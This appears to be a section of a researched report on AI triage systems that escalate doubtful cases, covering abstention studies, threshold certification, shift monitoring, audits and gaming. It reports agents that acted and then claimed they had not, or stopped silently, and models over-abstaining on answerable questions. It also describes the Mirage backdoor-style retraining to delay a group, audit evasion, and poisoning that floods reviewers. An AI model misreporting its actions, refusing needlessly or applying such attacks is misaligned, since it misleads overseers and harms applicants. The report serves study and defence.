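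Triage looks more like the true-or-false format, since a typical workflow has two verdicts, such as approve and refuse, and a third bin for doubtful cases. An institution that puts all three in one prompt should be prepared for many cases to land in the ambiguous bin, although results from logic puzzles may not carry over to case files. The two-turn protocol might help, because the model must make a prediction before it sees the option to escalate, but neither study compared the two layouts. A larger model might also help, since the effect had largely disappeared in the versions of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

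Simple accuracy scores can also make a cautious model look worse than it is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, while the 9-billion-parameter version did so for 93. The larger model was right on fewer claims overall, 156 against 186. But if a person checks every claim marked "not enough information", the errors that matter are those on the claims the model decided, where the larger model made 28 errors and the smaller one 50. That is roughly 0.4 fewer errors per additional review, about the same as from escalating the hardest group in the earlier cost example.

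The rest of the conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement in the assistant's voice lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised another model's rate, that of gpt-oss, by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may be reasonable, since the user was asking the model to confirm a claim that the evidence did not support.

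Some evidence from inside the models suggests that abstaining is partly a general tendency to hold back. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that accompanies abstention on factual questions. Strengthening this pattern raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on questions where abstaining was appropriate. It also made the models withhold a normal reply to between 64% and 90% of conversational openers, such as "what's up?".

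### Questions that have no answer

Ling and colleagues studied models that abstain when they could answer. The opposite failure is to answer when no answer is possible. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the main collection of tests for this failure, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. A loan file with no income figure would pose the same difficulty.

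A test of 20 models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation found results ranging from nearly perfect abstention on one dataset to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention the same or worse. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, helped without causing many needless abstentions.

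The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize a problem as unsolvable and still answer it. By contrast, Ling and colleagues found that in 40.6% of the cases where a model wrongly chose "Unknown", its written reasoning had reached the correct answer. An institution that stores only the final label would lose useful information in both situations. But the reasoning is an imperfect substitute for the label. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they got more false alarms.

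### Stated confidence and second passes

An institution can ask the model for a confidence score instead of offering an "unsure" option, and escalate the cases with low scores. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried this with GPT-5.6 Terra in August 2026. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Lail had set each die's bias, so the error of every prediction was known exactly.

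The model's confidence averaged 90.9 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had weak hints that the die was loaded, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. With the most detailed descriptions, its predictions were almost perfect, but its confidence averaged 14.8. Escalating the dice on which the model was least confident did no better than picking dice at random. Perhaps the model interpreted the question differently from one description to the next, for instance as the chance of getting the exact counts right. That would help explain the numbers, but it wouldn't make them more useful.

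Lail's second experiment used real human judgments. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the model had to predict how the 100 answers were split. Its error was about three times what sampling noise alone would produce, yet its confidence averaged about 90. Lail also compared ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for expert labeling. Labeling the pairs where the model was least confident removed 8.1 units of error, labeling random pairs removed 8.3, and labeling the pairs with the fewest existing human labels removed 14.3.

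A model can be unsure because it has too little information about a case or because experts disagree about it. More labels provide some of the missing information but don't resolve the disagreement. A triage workflow that doesn't distinguish the two sends contested cases to a single reviewer, so the verdict depends on who is on duty. Lail's method for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart worked well on the dice but did no better on the sentence pairs than the simple rule of starting with the fewest labels.

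Another approach is to have the model review its own doubtful cases. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini screened titles and abstracts to find medical studies worth reading in full. If it reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "borderline" or "unclear", the software sent the record back to it with the output of a separate classifier. The software sent back 22.2% of records, and the model did not change its decision on any of them.

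Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that language models cannot triage their own doubtful cases, but their finding of zero changes on a second pass may be a software artifact. A second pass on 22% of records should have raised the average from 324 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 415 per record, but the recorded average was 323. The software also stored replies under a key that does not distinguish the two passes, so the second request may have returned the first reply. Even if the finding is real, the same model did both passes, so the result does not show what a human reviewer would have changed.

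### Larger models and simulated reviewers

Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models. For the strongest models of late 2026, the best comparable figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose nothing for declining to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, including those where the model declined.

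Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, while *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives 88% for the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview on an earlier set of questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. In triage terms, counting partial answers as declined, Fable 5.1 had a coverage of about 90% and a selective risk of about 24%, compared with about 63% and about 7% for Carbon.

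Frontier models, like small ones, thus differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, and a newer version can be less cautious than the one it replaces. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor, and its hallucination rate rose 14 percentage points to 50%. All these figures concern facts recalled from memory, so they are only a rough guide to how a model would handle a case file.

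Tests of agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks, come closer to real casework. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by one change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that made it wrong to go ahead with the altered task. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the normal tasks correctly and stopped in 59.1% of the altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same and was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

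Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with only 28% of pairs fully correct. In one example, a file's own data listed its version as 2024 while the official registry listed 2025. A person should review such conflicts. The models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as by moving money, than with tasks that only required a report. In 17.8% of the altered tasks, the agent took no action but didn't say that it had stopped, so a case handled this way would get neither a verdict nor a reviewer. In another 2.6%, the agent carried out the action and then claimed that it hadn't.

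In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of necessary information from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a human. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 86%. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 39% and 17%. A single unfilled gap is enough to fail a task, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the models' weakness at asking. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%.

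The "human" in this test was another language model, which returned a stored answer if the question was relevant. A real reviewer could get tired, make the agent wait in a queue or defer to the agent's guess, and the test included none of this. No experiment in this section sent escalated cases to live reviewers, so the results show which cases a model passes on but not whether the final verdicts improve.

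It seems that models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and for covering more of the missing information. The model improved at both and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database work and programming.

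## Whether the ambiguous bin holds up when cases change

Institutions usually set a threshold using past cases whose correct verdicts they know. Statistical methods can then limit how often the clear bin is wrong, provided that later cases resemble the earlier ones. If the later cases differ, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner, that limit no longer holds, and the system may keep closing cases that a person should decide.

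### How to certify a threshold

A common procedure comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). The institution sets aside labeled cases not used in training, picks a target, such as an error rate of at most 5% in the clear bin, and lists candidate thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the cases the system would have closed, $n$, and the errors among them, $x$, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It adopts the lowest threshold whose limit is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, every case goes to a reviewer.

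The procedure needs an upper limit because a small sample can contain few errors by luck. The limit $U$ is the error rate at which $n$ cases would contain $x$ or fewer errors with only a small probability $\delta'$. If the sample has no errors at all, $U$ solves $(1-U)^n = \delta'$, so

$$U = 1 - (\delta')^{1/n}.$$

The more thresholds an institution tests, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by chance. An institution that accepts a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold and has 50 candidates can divide that allowance by 50, which leaves 0.2% for each. It can also test the candidates from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure, without dividing the allowance. Such guarantees hold however bad the model is, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, but a bad model will have a small clear bin.

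Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, gives each case a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A workflow can close the cases whose set has a single answer and escalate the rest. But the 90% is an average over all cases, including the escalated ones. At that rate, 100 of 1,000 sets can miss the right answer. If 400 of the 1,000 cases have a single answer and all 100 misses fall among them, a quarter of the closed cases will have the wrong answer.

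Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Any calibration case or new case could just as well have turned up in the other group.

No guarantee can cover an unseen shift in cases without some assumption about what has changed, for example that only the proportions of familiar kinds of case are different. Suppose a bank's model receives loan applications from farmers for the first time and gives most of them 99% confidence. It could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, with the same past cases, new applications and scores. Any rule based on that information would close the same applications either way, so the only rule that is safe in both situations is to escalate every farmer's application.

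### Too few cases to certify

Certification can also fail for lack of data. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested whether compressed versions of eleven language models could stand in for the full-size originals in accepting or rejecting information that another model had extracted from patients' case reports. The compressed model closed the cases it was confident about and escalated the rest to the original. The arithmetic is the same when the cases are escalated to a person. An "error" here is a disagreement with the original model, not necessarily a clinical mistake.

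Lazem and Teahan certified acceptances and rejections separately, with a target error rate of 5% for each. They allowed a 10% chance of a false certification, which leaves 0.1% per test when divided across 50 thresholds and two kinds of decision. The compressed BioMistral-7B rejected only 4 of the 1,250 calibration cases. Even if all 4 rejections were right, the upper limit on their error rate would be $1 - 0.001^{1/4}$, or 82.2%. OpenBioLLM-70B made 91 rejections, so its limit would be at least 7.3%. Neither model could meet the target for rejections at any threshold, so all their rejections went to the original model.

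By the same formula, a 5% target requires at least 135 error-free cases. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had 145 rejections, but too many of them disagreed with the original, so its best limit was 8.4%. An institution that rarely refuses anyone may therefore be unable to certify automatic refusals, no matter how many approvals it has on record.

### Four kinds of shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, both very small models by 2026 standards, on four familiar tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. They certified thresholds on separate cases from those tasks, and in some methods they added two other tasks as examples of unfamiliar ones. They then tested the models under four kinds of shift.

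New subject matter lowered accuracy the most. Qwen3-4B was right on 91% of familiar cases, 71% of exam questions from many subjects, 60% of financial tweets and 56% of messages from bank customers, which it had to sort into 77 categories. On the tweets and bank messages, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, so no threshold could have produced a useful clear bin.

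Those two sets nevertheless did little harm, because a certified threshold on a learned risk score closed none of them in simulated streams of cases. The exam questions were more dangerous because they resembled the familiar tasks and the models answered many of them wrongly with high confidence. The target error rate was 10%, but the same method closed 66.5% of the exam questions for Qwen3-4B with an error rate of 16.0%, and 18.2% for Qwen3-0.6B with an error rate of 27.3%.

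A change in base rates means that some correct answers become more common. Saeed and colleagues made certain news topics up to 100 times as frequent as others. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by at most 4 points from its average on familiar tasks, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose, partly because news was one of the easier tasks.

Base rates do matter when the system errs more on one label than on another. If a share $w$ of the clear bin consists of rejections, its error rate is

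$$R = w R_{\text{reject}} + (1-w) R_{\text{accept}},$$

which changes with $w$ even if the model performs exactly as before on each kind of case. Lazem and Teahan varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50%. With a single threshold for both decisions, the worst of the eleven models exceeded the 5% target at every share, and its disagreement rate reached 9.5%. With a separate threshold for each decision, the worst model stayed below 4%, because a limit on both rates also limits any mixture of them. This protection lasts only while the cases behind each decision stay the same.

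Cases can also belong to a class the system has never seen. Saeed and colleagues gave the models customer requests and a list of 15 purposes, but half the requests fitted none of them. When the list included "none of the above", accuracy was only 5 to 7 points lower than on familiar tasks. In a harsher test, they removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. The learned score escalated 36% of these cases for Qwen3-0.6B and 17% for Qwen3-4B and closed the rest. An intake form without an "other" category could cause the same problem.

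Changes to the option list that leave the task intact, such as reordering or rewording the options, lowered the scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B by less than 2 points each on average. Adding a nearly identical option lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 2.

### How often each method broke its target

Saeed and colleagues trained each model three times and tested it on nine shifted sets of cases, for 27 tests per method. The table shows how many tests had an error rate above the 10% target, and the average coverage.

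| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above target | Coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests above target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

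The second and third methods certify the threshold the same way and differ only in the score. A top probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77. The learned score also accounts for the number of options and the gap between the top two, which probably explains why it did better across tasks.

The full method also checks whether a case lies far from familiar data and, if so, applies a stricter threshold. This made little difference. Applying the stricter threshold to every case gave the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it still needs confirmation.

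A method can have few violations simply because it closes few cases. With a 5% target, the full method had no violations, but it closed none of the shifted cases for Qwen3-0.6B and only 1.4% for Qwen3-4B. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model that the researchers did not fine-tune, had no violations at the 10% target with the simple top-probability score.

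### Monitors that miss a change

An institution can also monitor incoming cases for signs of a shift. Saeed and colleagues simulated this with 200 familiar cases followed by 200 in which some or all came from a shifted source. When all of the later cases involved new subject matter or new classes, monitors based on distance from familiar data detected the change 97% or 98% of the time, usually within about a dozen cases.

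The monitors based on confidence or on distance caught at most 1% of changes in base rates, because the mix of answers had changed but each news item still looked ordinary and the model was as confident about it as before. The monitor that worked counts the labels the model predicts in a window of 50 cases and uses a chi-squared test to compare them with the usual proportions. It works without the correct answers, and it caught 95% of complete base-rate changes for Qwen3-0.6B and 99% for Qwen3-4B, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams with no change, respectively.

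The institution can't tell from such an alarm what to do, because a sudden rise in predicted fraud may reflect more fraud or a failing model. On the exam questions, switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm cut the share of streams that broke the error target from 98% to 44% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 100% to 84% for Qwen3-4B. But on the requests with new classes, the switch raised that share from 20% to 38% for Qwen3-0.6B, because the few cases the system still closed were no safer than before.

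None of these monitors can detect a change in the correct answer when the cases and the model's outputs look the same. If a regulator tightens the rules on lending, last year's model may approve the same applications with the same confidence and be wrong about many of them.

### One model at three hospitals

The same system can also be worth using at one hospital but not another. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) applied one AI model to 1,612 past MRI examinations from two Dutch hospitals and one in Norway. The model consists of 15 submodels trained on 7,756 scans from a fourth hospital. When the submodels agreed closely, the simulated system closed the case as positive or negative. Otherwise it used the radiologist's original reading.

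Fransen and colleagues counted a reduction in workload only if the combined system caught significantly more of the serious cancers than the radiologists had. They allowed its specificity, the share of men without serious cancer whom it correctly cleared, to be up to 10 percentage points lower. Under these criteria, the system could close 20% of scans at the first hospital, 10% at the second and none at the third. When they allowed a drop of only 5 points, they found no significant reduction in workload at any of the hospitals.

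The AI did best at the third hospital, so unfamiliar scans are unlikely to explain the result there. That hospital's scanners all came from Siemens, as did those used for the training data, while the second hospital used only Philips machines. The third hospital's radiologists were also much better, so the AI had less to add. They caught 95% of serious cancers at a specificity of 78%, compared with 83% at a specificity of 58% and 86% at 54% at the other two hospitals. The third hospital also had only 200 patients, so closing 10% of cases meant just 20 scans, too few to show a modest benefit.

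Fransen and colleagues still had to tune the cut-off on the submodels' disagreement for each hospital. They used a standard formula, and the resulting cut-offs marked about a third of the scans as certain at all three hospitals. The cut-off was 0.094 at the first hospital, 0.087 at the second and 0.037 at the third, so a shared value would have produced clear bins of very different quality.

The comparison somewhat favors the radiologists. Men whose scans they rated low-risk had no biopsy and counted as free of serious cancer, so the AI could get no credit for finding a cancer the radiologists missed.

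### Groups for which abstaining works badly

A system can meet its target on average and still miss it for a particular group. Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstaining on uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups.

Suppose a model has learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating a chest tube with lung disease. It will then make high-confidence errors on sick patients who don't have a tube yet. Raising the confidence threshold will remove many of its low-confidence correct answers for that group but leave the high-confidence errors in place.

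For example, suppose the model gets 810 of 900 majority cases right and 60 of 100 minority cases, or 90% and 60%. After abstaining, it keeps 670 majority cases, of which 650 are right, and 55 minority cases, of which 30 are right. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but accuracy is now 97% for the majority and 55% for the minority, so the gap has grown from 30 points to about 42.

The gap in accuracy between groups before any abstention is a strong warning sign, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well for models that are already equally accurate across groups. One way to train such a model is group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. Developers who use this method usually need to know which group each training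 case belongs to.

Lazem and Teahan later found a similar problem with groups defined by the model's own decision. With a single threshold, the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B met the 5% target overall but disagreed with the original on 17.4% of its rejections. Separate thresholds solved this by sending every rejection to the original model. Using the same remedy for demographic groups would require about as many calibration cases for each group. Small groups would often have too few, and all their members would wait for a reviewer while most other people got an immediate answer. Jones and colleagues left open how to weigh that kind of inequality.

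### Better scores and cautious fallbacks

If confidence is unreliable under a shift, a different score might pick out errors better. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of case $x$ among the cases the model gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

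$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

Each case can be ranked by a ratio: the density of similar cases among those the model gets right, divided by their density among those it gets wrong. For any given share of correct answers that the system needlessly escalates, closing the cases with the highest ratio lets through the fewest wrong answers. Nobody knows the two densities, so one of Heng and Soh's methods estimates the ratio by comparing how close a new case lies to past cases that the model got right and to ones that it got wrong. They then add the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs to this estimate.

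They tested this on photographs mixed with sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. Averaged over all coverage levels and image sets, the error rate among closed cases was 5.0%, compared with 8.4% using the top probability and 5.7% using only the gap between outputs. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination lowered the error rate only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

Distance from familiar data was a poor guide by itself, because unfamiliar cases are sometimes easy and familiar-looking ones are sometimes hard. In Heng and Soh's image tests, plain distance scores did worse than the top probability. Saeed and colleagues found that adding distance to their risk score increased the number of violations. The likelihood ratio avoids part of this problem, but it is estimated from past errors and may miss a new kind of error. It also only ranks cases, so the institution still has to set a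 threshold.

A more cautious approach is to send every unfamiliar case to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The penalty was 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. At the original station, Chow's rule had the lowest penalty of the policies tested, at 0.416 units per day. Using a risk estimate that combined six kinds of signal resulted in a penalty of 0.567, although the estimate ranked the model's errors slightly better.

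At ten other river stations, the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but Chow's rule put only 8% to 36% of days in the ambiguous bin for human review. The alternative policy had a gate that compared each day's readings with the training data. If the readings were farther from that data than 95% of training days, the gate set the estimated chance of error to at least 50%. Even if the error would only be a false alarm, the expected loss is then at least 1.5, which is more than that of a review, so the day goes to a person.

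The gate flagged every day at all ten stations, so reviewers checked every day, at a loss of 1 per day. This was the lowest loss of any policy at eight stations, provided that reviewers never erred and had unlimited time. When reviewers were 95% accurate and had to check exactly half of the days, the gated policy and Chow's rule performed almost equally, with losses of 1.77 and 1.78. The gate correctly indicated that the model was unsuited to these stations, but it couldn't identify the days on which the model was wrong. An institution in this position needs labeled local cases before it can resume triage.

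### Auditing the clear bin

If a design closes the cases labeled clear without human review, reviewers' records don't cover those cases. A lender has a similar gap in its data, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The remedy is an audit in which a person decides a random sample of the closed cases again, preferably without seeing the AI's label.

Random sampling also avoids the exchangeability problem. The audited cases come from the current clear bin, so they are exchangeable with the rest of it, however much cases have changed since calibration. The result is valid only for the period sampled, so the institution has to repeat the audit.

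The formula for an error-free sample gives the size of the audit. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, an institution needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 cases without a single error. If the audit is to tolerate one error, it needs 473 cases, and for two it needs 628. The institution has to fix the size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

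Good systems will often fail the smallest version of this audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 cases has no errors only 22% of the time. The audit needs roughly 1,900 cases to give such a system an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a large increase in the error rate takes far fewer. If the rate has risen to 10%, a sample of 29 cases contains at least one error 95% of the time, although 25% of such samples would contain an error even at a rate of 1%.

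An overall audit reveals little about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the clear bin would contribute about 6 of the 299 cases. Even if all 6 were right, the group's error rate could be as high as 39%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would take another 299 cases from that group alone.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to catch with an audit. In the Norwegian screening example, radiologists had found cancer in 15 of the 55,150 examinations that the AI would have closed. A random audit of 299 of these examinations would have less than a 10% chance of including any of those cancers. Showing that the cancer rate is below 0.1% would require auditing 2,995 examinations and finding no cancer in any of them.

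Because auditors make mistakes too, someone else has to check each disputed label before it counts as an error. An auditor may also agree with a wrong label, and that error stays hidden unless a later event, such as a cancer diagnosis, reveals it.

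## How the ambiguous bin can be gamed

Cases can also change because somebody wants a different label. An institution can use the ambiguous bin to stall people it doesn't want to serve. Applicants can disguise an ambiguous case as clear or overload the reviewers, and employees can adjust the sorting to meet a target. Training a language model with a badly chosen reward can make it escalate far too much or too little, even though the model has none of these motives.

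### Institutions that want to delay people

A lender that openly refuses a certain group may attract a regulator's attention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a less visible method, in which the lender makes its model's predictions uncertain for that group. Members of the group then go into a slow review with extra requirements, and some give up without ever being refused.

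The technique, called Mirage, retrains a finished model to have low confidence in the targeted group while still favoring the correct label. With $C$ possible labels, the training aims to give the correct one a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where the lender chooses $\varepsilon$. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 60%, so a 91% threshold would send the whole group to review.

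Rabanser and colleagues tested this on a research dataset of loans, with a model that predicts repayment. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. This group made up 2.16% of the 9,000 test applicants. An audit of accuracy alone would miss the attack, because overall accuracy was 91.71% before it and 91.78% after it, and accuracy within the group stayed near 94%.

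The attack does show up in the calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the $N$ cases into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Mirage attack raised the model's overall calibration error from 0.0094 to 0.0292. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an error of 0.01 to 0.03, so the tampered model would pass at the loosest setting. But the error was 0.1135 in the confidence bin that Mirage targeted, so their proposed audit tests every bin separately.

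In this audit, the lender runs its model on reference cases, preferably ones the auditor has collected. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, shows that the results come from the model the lender committed to. The auditor never sees the model. For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per applicant on a laptop, or about an hour for all 9,000 applicants. For a model that predicts age from photographs, the estimated time was 333 seconds per image, or 18 days for the 4,741 test images.

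The audit depends on having enough reference cases from the targeted group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these cases, the attack became much harder to detect. A lender that supplies its own reference data could leave the group out. A lender could also use a milder version of the attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the gap in the targeted bin fell to 0.0419, but the group's confidence scores overlapped much more with everyone else's, so the lender would also delay many people it wanted to serve. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often miscalibrated by accident.

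A lender can delay a group without making the model's scores less calibrated, because well-calibrated scores can still rank cases badly. Suppose the model could be right 99% of the time for half of a group and 80% for the other half. If the lender withholds the information that separates the halves, the calibrated score for everyone is 89.5%. The whole group then falls below a 91% threshold and is delayed, and a calibration audit would not detect the problem.

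Leaving a group out of the training data could have a similar effect, because the model's uncertainty about that group would then be justified. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that a class with only 3.21% of the training examples made up to 100% of the escalated cases in some tests. Removing examples of a class from training produced the same kind of imbalance. These classes were categories the model had to predict, not groups of applicants, so the result only suggests what might happen in lending.

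Comparing escalation rates between groups would catch all of these methods, but it would also flag many honest lenders. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that groups with thin credit histories tend to get more uncertain predictions, and so more manual reviews and longer waits, even without manipulation. Cases can also be harder in some groups than in others. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category, but on 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The study doesn't treat the age gap as unfair, because no group was escalated more than the difficulty of its cases warranted.

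A better check is to compare the model's stated confidence in escalated cases with how often its label is right. At 60% confidence, a calibrated model's label should be wrong about 40% of the time. In the group that Mirage targeted, the label would be wrong only about 6% of the time. This check needs no cryptography, but it misses applicants who give up before a verdict. Like any check based on repayment, it also misses applicants the lender refuses. The lender should therefore also record waiting times and withdrawals by group.

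### Applicants who disguise their cases

Models of strategic classification describe people who change how they appear to a classifier without changing what they are. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds an ambiguous bin to such a model. Applicants have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. They can raise their apparent score by a distance $d$ at a cost of $\gamma d^2$. Approval is worth 1 to them, so nobody will raise their apparent score by more than $K = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

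Take $K = 1$. Without an ambiguous bin, every unqualified applicant with a score between −1 and 0 pretends to have a score of 0 and gets approved. The table shows what happens when the institution escalates scores near 0 instead. The percentages are shares of all applicants.

| Scores escalated | Unqualified and approved | Sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% |
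| Between −1 and 1 | 0% | 25% |

The narrower bin halves the number of successful disguises because applicants now have to reach 0.5 to be approved. The bin ends up empty, since applicants who can reach 0.5 do so and the rest score low enough to be refused automatically. The wider bin stops every unqualified applicant and is the better choice if a review costs less than half as much as an error. Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the best ambiguous bin never leaves the institution worse off, since the institution can always choose not to have one.

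The wider bin also hurts qualified applicants. Those with true scores between 0 and 1 have to exaggerate too, which on average takes away a third of what approval is worth to them. Without the bin, they would have been approved without exaggerating.

Applicants sometimes gain from escalation, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. An applicant the software would refuse may prefer a lenient or hurried reviewer, and a scammer benefits if a post stays online while it waits for review. Such people have a reason to make a clear case look ambiguous, and widening the bin would help them.

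Disguised cases tend to leave a cluster of scores just above the threshold. An institution can look for this cluster without knowing any correct verdicts, but this check will miss people who overshoot the threshold. Random audits of the clear bin can also find disguised cases if the auditor checks facts outside the file, for example by calling an employer. An auditor who reads only the falsified file will probably agree with the label.

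### Overloading the reviewers

An attacker can also try to overwhelm the reviewers by sending them too many cases. Depending on the institution's rule for a full queue, either the attacker's weak cases get through without review or everyone has to wait.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed in the laboratory that outsiders can cause such an overload by tampering with the model. They studied systems that abstain unless they can prove that small changes to the input would not alter the answer. Corrupting 1% of the training data lowered the share of predictions with such a proof by up to 95 percentage points. The existing defenses they tried had little or no effect. Because the fault stays hidden until the attacker activates it, tests before deployment can look normal. Once the attack starts, a sudden rise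 in the escalation rate would reveal it, but a harmless change in the cases could cause the same rise.

Tampering can also send a case to the wrong reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) says it is the first study of such attacks on systems that choose between a model and several experts. Its simulated experts were right 94% of the time on their own categories of photographs and guessed on the rest, so a misrouted case got a nearly worthless review. The escalation rate wouldn't reveal this, because misrouting can leave the number of escalated cases unchanged.

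Outside the laboratory, the pressure on reviewers comes mostly from ordinary submissions, which AI has made much easier to write. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* gives 50 examples, including insurance claims, payment disputes and copyright takedown notices. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, describes research by Chris Schmitz on 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI flooding public services with requests. Complaints to the UK housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the increases, and many of the people filing have legitimate claims.

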